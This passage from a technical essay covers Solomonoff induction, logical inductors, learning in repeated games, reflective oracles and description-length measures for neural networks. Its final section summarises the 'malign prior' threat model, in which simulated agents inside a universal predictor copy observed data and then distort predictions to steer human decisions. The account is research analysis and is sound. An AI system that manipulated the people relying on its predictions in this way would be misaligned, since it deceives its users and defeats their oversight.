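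Garrabrant and colleagues call an algorithm a logical inductor if it can resist more versatile traders, who can buy and sell shares in any claim before anyone knows the answer and can base their trades on past prices. No trading strategy that a program can compute in polynomial time may make unlimited profits against the algorithm while risking only a limited loss.

A logical inductor's price for a claim cannot swing between 40 and 60 cents forever, because a trader could then make unlimited profits. The trader would buy one share at 40 cents, sell it at 60, and repeat, making 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40 cents of its initial money. Other traders can profit if claims priced at 80 cents repeatedly turn out to be true 90% of the time, which forces the inductor to correct its estimates.

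The algorithm works through a list of all such traders, adding more over time and limiting their losses with budgets. Each day, it looks for prices at which their combined trades can make almost no profit. The budgets play a similar role to prior weights, since traders further down the list start with less influence and successful traders gain influence. But the algorithm chooses its prices by balancing all the trades at once rather than by conditioning on an observation.

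Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns many patterns in the results of computations before it can check those results directly. For example, if a program's outputs always fall in a certain range, the inductor learns this before it can compute them. If no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, it comes to give each possible digit a probability of about 10%. They acknowledge that their algorithm is inefficient and that its guarantees apply only in the long run. They give no bound for short sequences comparable to M's bound of K bits.

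### A logical inductor inside M

Their paper also shows that a logical inductor's beliefs dominate M in the limit of unlimited thinking time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the inductor can learn from observations "given enough time to think". To use it as a predictor, someone has to decide when it should stop thinking. For example, they could give it the first n symbols, run it for n of its trading days, and use its price for the claim that the next symbol is 1 as the probability of a 1, assigning the remaining probability to the symbol 0.

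This produces a computable predictor, so M contains it and the usual regret bound applies, however its prices change from day to day. Putnam's argument also applies, and would still apply if the inductor ran for n² days instead of n.

M does not depend on when the inductor reached its conclusion. Suppose a symbol will reveal the result of a long calculation. One inductor works out the answer a year before the symbol appears, and another works it out a second before. If they make the same predictions whenever symbols arrive, they are the same hypothesis, even though only the first would have been useful to someone who had to act sooner.

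### Beliefs that no symbol can test

Placing a learner inside M preserves its predictions of each symbol from the earlier ones. Doing so can leave out advice from outside the sequence, the learner's computation time, and its beliefs about things that no symbol ever reveals.

The last omission would matter to the food inspector if she were comparing two explanations for her positive tests, that the strips are contaminated and that every dish in the kitchen is infected. Both predict a positive result every time, so they count as one hypothesis with one weight when the data are only her test results. She could use M to predict her next thousand results almost perfectly and still not know whether to close the restaurant or buy new strips. She could find out by dipping a strip in clean water and adding the result to the data.

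## Players who must predict other learners

An opponent in a game may choose each move by predicting the other player's, whereas a test strip's colour doesn't depend on what the food inspector expects. A correct hypothesis about such an opponent therefore has to contain a learning procedure.

### An opponent who counts

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar from the mismatcher if the two sides agree and loses a dollar if they differ. Suppose the mismatcher uses fictitious play, a classic learning rule in game theory. The mismatcher then counts the matcher's past moves and plays whatever would do best if those frequencies were the probabilities of the next move. This means showing tails if the matcher has shown more heads than tails so far, and heads if the matcher has shown more tails. We assume the mismatcher also shows heads when the counts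 are tied.

As Nachbar pointed out in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996), an impatient player who starts with a certain kind of prior over fixed biases would choose these moves. If the prior makes every bias equally likely, the player predicts with Laplace's rule and acts on those predictions.

A matcher who treats their own moves as given can predict this opponent perfectly with a program for the counting rule. Suppose that program is 100 bits long. The alternative is a program that lists the mismatcher's moves. Suppose the matcher plays in pairs of rounds, flipping a coin to choose the first move and then showing the opposite side. The counts are level at the start of each pair, so the mismatcher opens with heads. The mismatcher's second move is the opposite of the coin flip, so each pair adds one unpredictable bit to the list. On average, the list is as long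 as the counting rule after 200 rounds, and after a million rounds it is about 500,000 bits long.

A matcher who knows the counting rule can win every round by alternating heads and tails. The mismatcher then alternates too, so the short list "heads, tails, heads, tails" predicts those moves equally well. The two hypotheses make different predictions if the matcher does something else. After two heads in a row from the matcher, the counting rule predicts tails and the list predicts heads. The counting rule covers every possible sequence of the matcher's moves, while a table of replies to them would need 1,023 entries for a ten-round game and roughly twice as many with each further round.

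If both players use fictitious play, with ties going to heads, the first ten rounds go like this:

| Player | Moves |
|---|---|
| Matcher | H H H T T T T T T T |
| Mismatcher | H T T T T T H H H H |

The runs keep getting longer. Nachbar notes that each player comes to believe the other is flipping a fair coin, although neither is randomising. A short program could predict the whole game, but the players consider only fixed biases.

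### What a grain of truth delivers

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked in 1993 when players can avoid such mistakes. A strategy assigns probabilities to a player's next move after every possible history of the game. A player's belief contains a grain of truth if it is a mixture of strategies that gives positive weight to the opponent's actual strategy.

By dominance, the player's predictions then have bounded regret relative to that strategy. They also merge strongly with the true probabilities, even if the opponent keeps learning and never settles into a fixed pattern.

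Kalai and Lehrer combined this with the assumption that each player discounts later payoffs and chooses a best reply, a strategy that maximises expected payoff given the player's beliefs. They proved that play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing only their own strategy. This holds for any ε above zero, however small, once enough time has passed. Players may still be wrong about how the opponent would respond to moves that nobody makes.

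*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the condition with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some date, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever weights a player puts on the dates, the best reply is another strategy of the same kind. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

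Letting the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is enough to put the best reply outside this class. A player who thinks the opponent might forgive a defection can have reason to try cooperating again after both have defected, which none of the listed strategies would do.

### Best replies that leave the class

Nachbar gives a similar example for matching pennies. Each player considers three strategies for the other: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin flip every round. Suppose each strategy has a weight of 1/3. After seeing one head, the matcher gives another head a probability of 5/6 and should show heads. After one tail, the matcher should show tails. The matcher's best reply therefore depends on the other player's first move, but none of the three strategies responds to the other player's moves.

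Suppose both players open with heads. The matcher expects another head and shows heads again. The mismatcher also expects heads, so it shows tails. The matcher has now seen one head and one tail, which rules out every hypothesis except a fair coin. Against a fair coin every move is equally good, so the matcher may as well keep showing heads, and the mismatcher keeps showing tails. The matcher then loses every round while predicting a 50% chance of winning the next one.

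A larger class has the same problem. For any deterministic matcher strategy s, if the opponent's class contains s, or a version with heads and tails swapped, it should also contain the strategy that predicts s and shows the other side, since that takes only a few extra lines of code. A matcher who plays s against this opponent loses every round, whereas flipping a coin would break even on average. A matcher who could learn to predict this opponent would eventually stop following s, so s was not a best reply to the matcher's beliefs.

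Randomising doesn't help. If a randomised strategy is a best reply, so is every deterministic strategy that only makes moves the randomised one might make. Nachbar assumes that the class contains at least one of these deterministic strategies, since they are simpler, and the argument above rules that strategy out.

Nachbar calls a class neutral if it treats the players and their moves alike, doesn't depend on the payoffs, and includes simple variants of its members. For matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and several other games, he proves that no beliefs let a player both learn to predict every strategy in a neutral class and have a best reply inside it. He proves the same for sufficiently impatient players in other games without a weakly dominant strategy. In the version published in 1997, he concludes that each player will choose a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be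 played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extends the theorem to a weaker diversity condition on beliefs.

Players may still be able to learn equilibrium play in games that Nachbar's theorem covers. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that convergence to equilibrium requires only that players can learn optimal play, not every strategy in the class. He finds that they can learn optimal play in many of these games, including coordination games.

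### The best reply to M

The universal prior gives every computable strategy a positive weight, so it might seem to avoid the problem. It loses at most 100 bits against the fictitious player.

Suppose the matcher predicts with M and always shows the side to which M assigns the higher probability for the mismatcher. By Putnam's diagonal argument, no program can compute this strategy. If one could, another program could always show the opposite side, and M would never learn to predict that program's choices. Nachbar's theorem extends the conclusion to players who also care about later rounds.

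M also contains hypotheses that programs can only approximate from below, but the matcher's strategy isn't one of those either. After each history, the strategy gives one side probability 1 and the other 0. A program that approximated both probabilities from below could wait until one rose above one half and then output that side, so the strategy would be computable.

A mismatcher who also predicts with M thus gives the matcher's strategy a weight of exactly zero. This puts no limit on the mismatcher's loss, whereas any positive weight, even 2^(−1,000), would have. Two players who use M might still predict each other well, but Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not guarantee it.

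Adding the missing strategy to the class can leave another one missing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that a player who considers one more strategy has different beliefs and so may have a different best reply, which the opponent must then consider too. That changes the opponent's best reply, and so on. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs over the strategies in that class.

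### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Leike and colleagues solve this problem with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it could not compute. Each question to a reflective oracle is whether a program T, which may use random numbers, outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than a fraction p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

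T can also query the oracle, even about itself. Suppose T queries whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, T outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer yes every time, so T would never output 1. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer no every time, so T would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2, which is consistent because the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2.

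M is missing some probability because some programs never produce an output. A reflective oracle assigns that probability consistently to the possible outputs, so every program defines a proper strategy. A program can list all these strategies, and Leike and colleagues show that a program with access to the oracle can also predict with a universal mixture of them.

The best reply stays in the class as well. With the oracle, a program can calculate the expected payoff of each move as precisely as it likes, but no finite precision reveals whether two moves are exactly equal. The program can ask the oracle instead. Let V(H) and V(T) be the expected payoffs of heads and tails, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and consider a program that outputs 1 with probability

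½ · (V(H) − V(T) + 1)

If heads is worth 0.8 and tails 0.6, the probability is 0.6. The oracle answers that this exceeds 1/2, so the player shows heads. If heads and tails are worth the same, the probability is 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then either move is a best reply.

A player who learns from a universal mixture and plays best replies is therefore an ordinary member of the opponent's hypothesis class. The opponent's prior gives this player a positive weight, and the usual regret bound applies.

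Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to this class because the class contains randomised strategies with no deterministic counterpart. In round t, one of these strategies queries the oracle for the move the t-th program on the list would make, then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, so in some round it makes a move that the randomised strategy never would.

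### Approximating the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that a program can approximate one in the limit. The program builds a series of tables of provisional answers. The k-th table covers the first k questions and rounds the probability of each answer to a multiple of 2^(−k). The program checks a table for contradictions by running the programs in its questions for k steps. It extends a table that passes, and backtracks if every extension fails. Each level has finitely many possible tables, so the answers eventually settle, though nobody can tell when they have. Strategies that use this oracle are limit-computable, which means that a program's successive estimates of each move's probability converge to the right value, but at an unknown rate.

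### Does play approach equilibrium?

Leike and colleagues stated that Kalai and Lehrer's result would apply to their class when the players know which game they are repeating. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, found that the earlier paper had neither proved this nor constructed the class of strategies it needed. They supplied both the proof and the class, and dropped the earlier claim that every player must know that the others are Bayesian.

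In matching pennies, their theorem implies that impatient players come close to showing each side half the time. Each player can learn to predict any strategy in the class, so a player with a predictable bias would lose to an opponent who exploited it. Although a Bayesian player never needs to randomise, the oracle makes its choice random when the two moves have equal expected payoffs.

One objection in the literature is that exact ties should almost never occur. Adding a tiny random amount to each payoff will nearly always make the players prefer one move and stop randomising. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable, so it cannot include perturbations by arbitrary real numbers. They add that the way the oracle assigns missing probability affects the players' mixtures enough to make exact ties possible.

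Players who don't know the game can do much worse. In an example by Leike and colleagues, the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever while the mismatcher always shows heads. The mismatcher wins only a third of the rounds and could win more by showing tails when the matcher shows heads. Each player has a grain of truth, but also a bad prior of the kind that kept AIXI from opening a door, so neither tries anything else.

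Thompson sampling again provides enough exploration. If all players use it, the probability that a given player could gain more than ε by changing strategy converges to zero. This holds for every computable game, including games that never repeat, and the players need not know at the start that other players exist. The result is asymptotic and gives no rate of convergence. A player may also never learn how the others would respond to moves it has stopped making.

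All these theorems assume that everyone consults the same reflective oracle. Different reflective oracles can complete the same program in different ways, and Wyeth and colleagues note that for any probability measure, some reflective oracle lets a program compute it. They find the assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest it might be more reasonable for people who share a culture. Unless the assumption is justified, the theorems show that mutual prediction among universal learners is consistent, but not that separately designed learners would achieve it.

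### Predicting oneself with the same mixture

An agent can also predict its own future moves. Wyeth and colleagues apply their construction to an agent that doesn't plan ahead, but learns a model of its own behaviour and chooses the move that would turn out best if it behaved as predicted afterwards. For the self-model to be accurate, the agent's own strategy has to be in the class it considers, and reflective oracles make this possible.

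*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues at Google, describes an agent that predicts its own actions and its observations with a single mixture of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates both the actions and the observations, including observations that depend on other agents. The agent's own actions are therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about what the other agents will do.

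Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a universal predictor that can reason consistently about universes whose agents use the same predictor. They call it the Reflective Universal Inductor and present it as an alternative to reflective oracles. They also prove that agents with a grain of truth converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's strategy is within ε of the best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. Under additional conditions, play approaches an equilibrium that reflects the agents' true similarities.

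A universal prior makes some similarity between an agent and its opponent likely from the start. Suppose an agent's program has 1,000 bits. Describing a universe with two copies of the agent might take 1,010 bits, because the program only has to be stated once. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents of that length takes about 2,000. A copy is therefore about 2^990 times as probable as any particular unrelated agent, but there are around 2^1,000 unrelated agents, so the agent would start with odds of roughly 1 to 1,000 that its opponent is a copy. If it had independent priors for itself and its opponent, the chance of a match would be about one in 2^1,000. Meulemans and colleagues prove more generally that, under a Solomonoff prior over universes, an agent's strategy and its environment always share some information.

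This can change what the agent does. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Let w be the probability that the opponent is a twin who will make the same move, and suppose that any other opponent cooperates half the time. The expected payoffs, given the agent's own move, are

cooperate: 3w + 1.5(1 − w)

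defect: w + 2.5(1 − w)

Cooperation scores higher if w is above 1/3. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, ten rounds in which both players make the same move would be enough to raise w above that threshold, because a stranger would match each move only half the time.

An agent that chooses this way follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, and recommends defecting even against a twin, because defecting adds 1 to the payoff whatever the opponent does. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential approach is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts.

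The prior favours hypotheses in which two agents share code, but this doesn't establish how similar the agents are. If both agents defect for ten rounds, "my opponent is my twin" predicts the opponent's moves no better than "my opponent always defects". Only the first hypothesis gives an agent a reason to cooperate in the eleventh round, and the agent can't tell the two hypotheses apart unless it changes its own move.

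## Neural networks: describing the weights or the training procedure

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into probabilities for the possible labels. The calculation depends on a long list of numbers called weights, and training adjusts them in small steps to reduce the log loss on a set of examples.

One trained network can represent two hypotheses, the finished network and the procedure that trained it. The finished network predicts every label with its final weights, so its program must contain them. The training procedure starts from an untrained network, predicts each label with its current weights, and then trains on the correct answer. Its program contains only the network's layout and the training code, but its early predictions are poor. A coin's bias takes perhaps 20 bits to store, so the choice between storing and learning it hardly matters after a few thousand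 flips. The choice can matter much more for a network, which can have millions of weights.

### Sending the labels of 60,000 digits

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, measured how many bits each approach takes. They imagined a sender who has a set of images and their labels, and a receiver who has only the images. The set was either MNIST, which contains 60,000 handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. If all ten labels are equally likely, each takes 3.32 bits.

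| How the sender encodes the labels | MNIST (thousands of bits) | CIFAR-10 (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All labels equally likely | 199 | 166 |
| Weights written as 32-bit numbers | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Weights after network compression | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Weights in a random subspace | over 9.3 | over 92.8 |
| Variational code | 22 to 24 | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 |

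The three rows that begin with "Weights" are two-part codes, but their figures cover only the weights, so the full messages would be longer. In the random subspace, training can adjust only 290 numbers for MNIST and 2,900 for CIFAR-10, and the resulting networks are much less accurate. The variational code describes each weight by a bell curve instead of an exact value, which saves bits on weights that don't need to be precise.

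In the prequential code for CIFAR-10, the sender transmits the first ten labels as if all classes were equally likely. Both sides then train identical networks on those ten examples, using the same random seed, and use the network's predictions to encode the next ten labels. They retrain after 20 labels, 40, 80 and so on, up to 40,960. The final message averages 0.9 bits per label, and the best network classifies 93.3% of new images correctly.

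Once the receiver has all the labels, they can repeat the full training run and obtain the final weights. The 45,300-bit message and the training program together therefore also describe the finished network to anyone who has the images. The weights of a network with similar accuracy take 428 million bits when written as 32-bit numbers.

The table leaves out the training program, which a universal prior would count. If that program took 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, the prequential totals would be about 104,000 bits for MNIST and 145,000 for CIFAR-10. Both would still be shorter than sending the labels without learning anything, though CIFAR-10 would lose most of its saving.

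### Why the prequential code won

Learning a coin's bias from n flips adds about ½ log₂ n bits of log loss for its one parameter. The 428 million bits correspond to about 13 million weights. With 50,000 labels, the same formula gives 7.8 bits per weight, or 104 million bits in total, which is about 2,300 times the length of the measured code. The formula assumes, among other things, that the data come from the model and that different parameter values give different predictions. Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks usually satisfy none of its assumptions.

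A prequential code doesn't have to specify any weight precisely. It is short when the network predicts new labels well throughout training, not just at the end.

The variational code did much worse even though training directly minimised its length. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimisation may have been imperfect, that independent bell curves may describe the plausible weights badly, or that even an exact Bayesian mixture might need a long code. They tried several priors over the weights with similar results and left the question open.

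The prequential code also suffered from the catch-up phenomenon. On CIFAR-10, the best network began to predict better than equal probabilities after about 1,000 labels, but it had used so many extra bits on the earlier labels that its total code length stayed higher until about 5,000. Choosing how long to train at each stage before making predictions reduced the total from 45,300 bits to 34,900. Specifying one of ten stopping points at each of 13 stages adds only about 43 bits to the description, so it saves more than 200 times as many bits as it adds.

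### How much of the message describes the network

The trained network can encode the training labels in fewer bits than the prequential code used. The difference is the regret of the training procedure relative to the trained network, and Blier and Ollivier interpret it as the amount of information the weights contain about the data.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove a version of this. They keep the images fixed and let the labels vary as they naturally would. Let T(θ) be the probability that training then ends at the weights θ, and T(θ|y) the probability that it does so given the actual labels y. If P(y) is the true probability of those labels, Bayes' rule gives

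T(y|θ) = T(θ|y) · P(y) / T(θ)

This is the probability of the labels for someone who knows only the images and the final weights. Yang and colleagues assume that the finished network gives the labels at least this much probability. If Q(y) is the probability the prequential code gives them, it follows that

regret ≥ log₂[T(θ|y) / T(θ)] + log₂[P(y) / Q(y)]

The average of the last term is never negative. If training is deterministic, T(θ|y) is 1, which leaves −log₂ T(θ). This is the length of the weights in an ideal code based on how often training produces each possible result. The average regret is therefore at least the average length of the weights in that code.

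T has no usable formula, so nobody can write this code down for a real network or check the assumption directly. Yang and colleagues expect the assumption to hold when many different sets of labels lead to the same weights. It fails if the network fits the labels badly, or memorises them so thoroughly that they can be recovered from the weights.

They also trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the regret with the gap between training and test error. The correlation was 0.92, against 0.08 for an estimate of the information the weights contain about the training set. Part of the 0.92 correlation follows from how the regret is defined. The regret adds up a network's losses on labels it had not yet seen and subtracts its losses on the same labels after training, which is close to how one measures the gap.

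The inequality also implies a very loose guarantee about test error. With 50,000 training images and a regret of 45,000 bits, it does not rule out any test error rate at 95% confidence.

### Measuring what a data set can teach

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use codes for trained networks to compare data sets. They ask how much structure an observer with limited computing power can learn from a random data set X. Among all programs that assign probabilities to X within a time limit T, they choose the program P* that minimises

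|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E is the average over X. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, and its average log loss is the time-bounded entropy.

Fair coin flips have high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts them as well as possible. Finzi and colleagues prove that the same is true of a secure pseudorandom generator's output for an observer limited to polynomial time. M, by contrast, would eventually predict such output perfectly, just as it would predict the data scrambled with a 200-bit key.

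To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues usually train a network and calculate the length of a code for it. The prequential estimate takes the network's loss on each training item when it first arrived, subtracts the loss on that item after training, and adds up the differences. This sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Finzi and colleagues call the estimate heuristic. It subtracts one upper bound from another, so the result need not be an upper bound, and nothing guarantees that a program of that length would run within the time limit.

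Their more rigorous alternative, requential coding, trains a "student" network on artificial data from a "teacher" network. The receiver can use any data drawn from the teacher's distribution. If the teacher gives heads a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.6, encoding a particular flip of the teacher's coin with the student's predictions takes about 0.91 bits on average. Sending any flip with the right distribution takes only about 0.03 bits, plus a small overhead that becomes negligible for large batches. Adding up these bits over training gives the length of an explicit code for the student. Requential coding is 2 to 10 times slower than prequential coding and typically gives estimates several times smaller, but the two generally rank data sets similarly.

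The definition allows P* to be a program that trains as it reads the data. Such a program is only as long as its training code, and what it learns is counted in the log loss instead of its length. By the prequential estimate, it would need no more bits in total than a network trained beforehand on an equal amount of data, because the weights' estimated length equals the extra loss during training. The data would then have almost no epiplexity, however much the program learned from them. Requential codes for the weights are shorter, which can make storing the weights the better choice. The measurements also avoid the problem because they include only networks that finish training before they encode the data.

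### Simple rules that look complicated

Some of the measurements use elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, all either 0 or 1, and a cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits specify one. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, given the starting row:

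| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | apparently random | high | low |
| 54 | complex patterns | medium | high |

The programs that generate these data are almost equally short, and all take the same number of steps. The data differ in what a network with limited computation can learn from them. For rule 54, it can learn which patterns recur and how they collide, and this knowledge takes more bits to describe than the rule itself.

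The order of the data matters too. A network that reads the moves of a chess game and then predicts the final position can follow the moves. If it sees the final position first and predicts the moves, both the entropy and the epiplexity are higher. After further training, networks that had learned from this harder order were better than the others at judging which side was ahead, and about equally good at chess puzzles.

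Internet text had more epiplexity than chess games. Small images had the least, and over 99% of their information was random. Finzi and colleagues suggest this helps explain why training on text is useful for so many other tasks. They add that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a network learns will be relevant to a given task.

For larger data sets, they used published scaling laws, in which the excess loss after n tokens falls as (D₀/n)^β, where D₀ and β depend on the kind of data. With unlimited computing power, adding up the excess over the final loss across N tokens gives an epiplexity of

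β/(1−β) · D₀^β · N^(1−β)

If β is 0.3, a thousand times as much data contains 126 times as many bits of learnable structure. With Laplace's rule, learning a coin's bias from a thousand times as many flips takes only about five more bits.

### Networks that learn without changing their weights

Suppose we train a network on many sequences of flips, each from a different coin, with all biases equally likely. Each coin follows a fixed rule, but the input doesn't identify the coin, so the network minimises its expected log loss by averaging over the biases, which gives Laplace's rule. If training succeeds, the network can do this with its weights fixed, because the counting takes place in its internal activity as it processes the flips. Researchers call this in-context learning.

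Finzi and colleagues measured how much description length such a procedure adds, using data from random Markov chains with eight symbols. The network first saw all, part or none of a chain's table of probabilities, and then had to predict a sequence of 512 symbols. It could look up the visible probabilities, but had to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence. When only part of the table was hidden, the network needed both methods, and the epiplexity was higher than when all or none of it was hidden. The program that generated the sequences contained no procedure for estimating probabilities, but the network had to learn one to predict well when probabilities were hidden.

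*In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) shows that in-context learning amounts to prequential coding. When a network predicts each item of a data set from the earlier ones, its total log loss equals the data set's prequential code length, with the network itself as the learning procedure. Training the network on many data sets therefore optimises it to give short prequential codes on average.

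A complete description must also include the learner. A network trained on only one data set could store the answers in its weights, and the prequential code would then look short because the learner already contained the information. Training on many data sets makes this harder and spreads the learner's length across them. Weights that take 10 million bits to describe add all 10 million to the description of a single data set, but only 10 bits per data set when a million share them.

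In one test problem, based on the game Mastermind, the network receives random guesses at a hidden code of eight digits, each from 1 to 6, and clues about how many digits are correct. There are about 1.7 million possible codes, so specifying one takes 20.7 bits. However many guesses it receives, an ideal learner that starts with all codes equally likely has a total loss at most 20.7 bits higher than that of a predictor that knows the code. The other problems involve linear relationships with random noise and combinations of three sine waves.

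Elmoznino and colleagues report that training to predict the next item produces models that work far better on new data than training that only reduces the error on examples already seen. They also found that current in-context learners can underfit and may fail on unfamiliar kinds of task.

They describe the models such a network infers as simple, because a short prequential code requires both a good fit and fast learning. But how fast the network learns a model depends on the tasks it trained on. After training on sine waves, a network might need more examples to learn a straight line than to learn another wave, even if the line has a shorter program. Training on next-symbol loss weights each task by how often it appears in training, and that frequency need not be related to program length.

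### Training on random programs

One can make the weights match program length by generating the training tasks with random programs, as Grau-Moya and colleagues proposed in 2024. They trained networks to predict the output of universal Turing machines, with limits on the programs' length and running time. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) explains that loosening these limits while enlarging the network and the training set should bring the best possible predictor closer to Solomonoff's mixture, provided that training can still find that predictor.

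Real training never quite reaches the best possible predictor. Li and Teng calculate what happens to the usual guarantees if a network's expected log loss over the whole sequence is within η bits of the minimum. For a source with weight w in the mixture, they prove that the network's total expected squared error, summed over all outcomes, is at most about

1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

For the exact mixture, the corresponding bound is 0.69 · log₂(1/w). The table compares the two bounds for a network that is within 0.001 bits of the minimum:

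| Weight of the source | Exact mixture | Network within 0.001 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−10) | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| 2^(−20) | 13.9 | 1,170 |
| 2^(−30) | 20.8 | 1.18 million |

The exact mixture's bound increases by the same amount with each additional bit of program length. The network's bound eventually doubles.

Li and Teng prove that, for infinitely many sources, the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Their construction uses a sequence whose opening is very improbable under the mixture. Suppose the opening has probability 2^(−20), and a network matches the mixture everywhere except on the 1,048 symbols that follow it, where it gives each possible symbol a probability of 50%. The network's expected log loss is less than 0.001 bits above the minimum, because the opening occurs only about once in a million sequences. But if the source always produces this sequence, those 1,048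 predictions add 524 to the total squared error.

The average result is much better. If tasks are as common in the test as in training, an error of η in the log loss raises the average squared error by only an amount proportional to η. If some tasks are up to C times as common in the test as in training, the bound is of order log C + Cη. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add artificial examples of important but rare tasks to the training data.

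A network trained on random programs may therefore never learn to use a particular learning procedure as well as M does. If the shortest program for Laplace's rule has 100 bits, a random input begins with that program with probability 2^-100. The network could still learn to imitate the rule for a while, because coins with a fixed bias that has a short description occur far more often in training. A mixture of those coins behaves much like Laplace's rule until there are enough flips to tell the coins apart.

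### Do networks follow Solomonoff's prior?

Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that the most advanced AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, but they describe the evidence as preliminary. Elmoznino and colleagues claim that standard training tends to find simple solutions, citing several works, including one by Mingard and colleagues.

A preference for simple solutions is not enough to show that a network follows Solomonoff's prior. The speed prior S_Fast also favours short programs, but it counts each bit of length twice. One would have to measure how quickly the preference declines with length, in a language chosen beforehand. The language must be fixed first because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, any prior favours simplicity in some language: one can design a code that gives the most probable sequences the shortest descriptions.

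For the same reason, every computable predictor closely matches some universal prior. Let ρ be the probability assignment of any network, good or bad, and consider the mixture

(1 − 2^(−1,000)) · ρ(x) + 2^(−1,000) · M(x)

This is a universal prior because it includes M. Its predictions are almost identical to the network's until M's total log loss is nearly 1,000 bits lower than the network's. So if we could choose the prior afterwards, even a network that ignored its input would look like a universal predictor for a long time. Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no computable network can match a universal prior on all data in the long run.

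Networks can also learn functions that have no short description. Blier and Ollivier replaced the MNIST labels with random ones, and a network trained in the ordinary way could still fit them. By a counting argument, with probability above 99.9%, no code can shorten such a list of 60,000 labels by more than 11 bits. When they used the variational code as the training objective instead, the weights contained no information about the random labels. That objective explicitly penalises information in the weights, so the result does not show that networks avoid complicated functions without such a penalty.

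The cellular automata provide a more direct test. A program that applies rule 30 for 48 steps is very short. If it is a few hundred bits long, M would lose at most that many bits in learning to predict the final rows. The networks that Finzi and colleagues trained on this rule predicted its output no better than chance.

The rule 54 experiment compared a network that predicts the final row directly with one that can work out the intermediate rows. With little computing power, the direct network did better, and its estimated description length grew as it learned more patterns. With enough computing power, the network that can work out the intermediate rows suddenly did better. The description length then dropped sharply, probably because this network had learned to apply the short rule step by step. M would have favoured the short rule from the beginning, since it doesn't penalise the time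 needed to compute the 48 steps. In this experiment, the networks behaved more like a prior with a time limit than like M.

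## Programs that contain reasoning agents

A short rule, applied enough times, can produce things that nobody wrote into the program. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. A pattern of ten live cells can grow forever, and in a variant called HighLife a pattern of twelve cells copies itself. If a program ran a world like this until living things evolved in it and learned to reason, it would contain learning procedures without any code for learning. Its weight in M would depend only on the length of the code for the rule, the starting pattern and which cells to print.

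Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that programs of this kind might hold much of M's weight, and that the agents inside them would have reasons to interfere with its predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) develops the argument. Suppose some people feed a camera's output to M and base an important decision on M's predictions. One of M's programs simulates a simple world whose inhabitants have worked out its physics. They realise that their world has a short program and therefore carries weight in universal priors elsewhere. They simulate other worlds, find the people with the camera, and arrange the cells they expect the program to print to match the camera's data. The program then predicts as well as its rivals and keeps its weight. Just before the decision, the inhabitants change the output to steer the people towards the choice the inhabitants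 want.

### Comparing the two programs

The competing program simulates our own world and prints what the camera records. Suppose this direct program takes D bits to specify the laws and starting conditions of our world, the camera's address in space and time, and a rule for turning the camera's state into symbols. The address alone could take about 326 bits, which is enough to pick out one cubic metre and one second in the observable universe if all places and times are equally easy to name.

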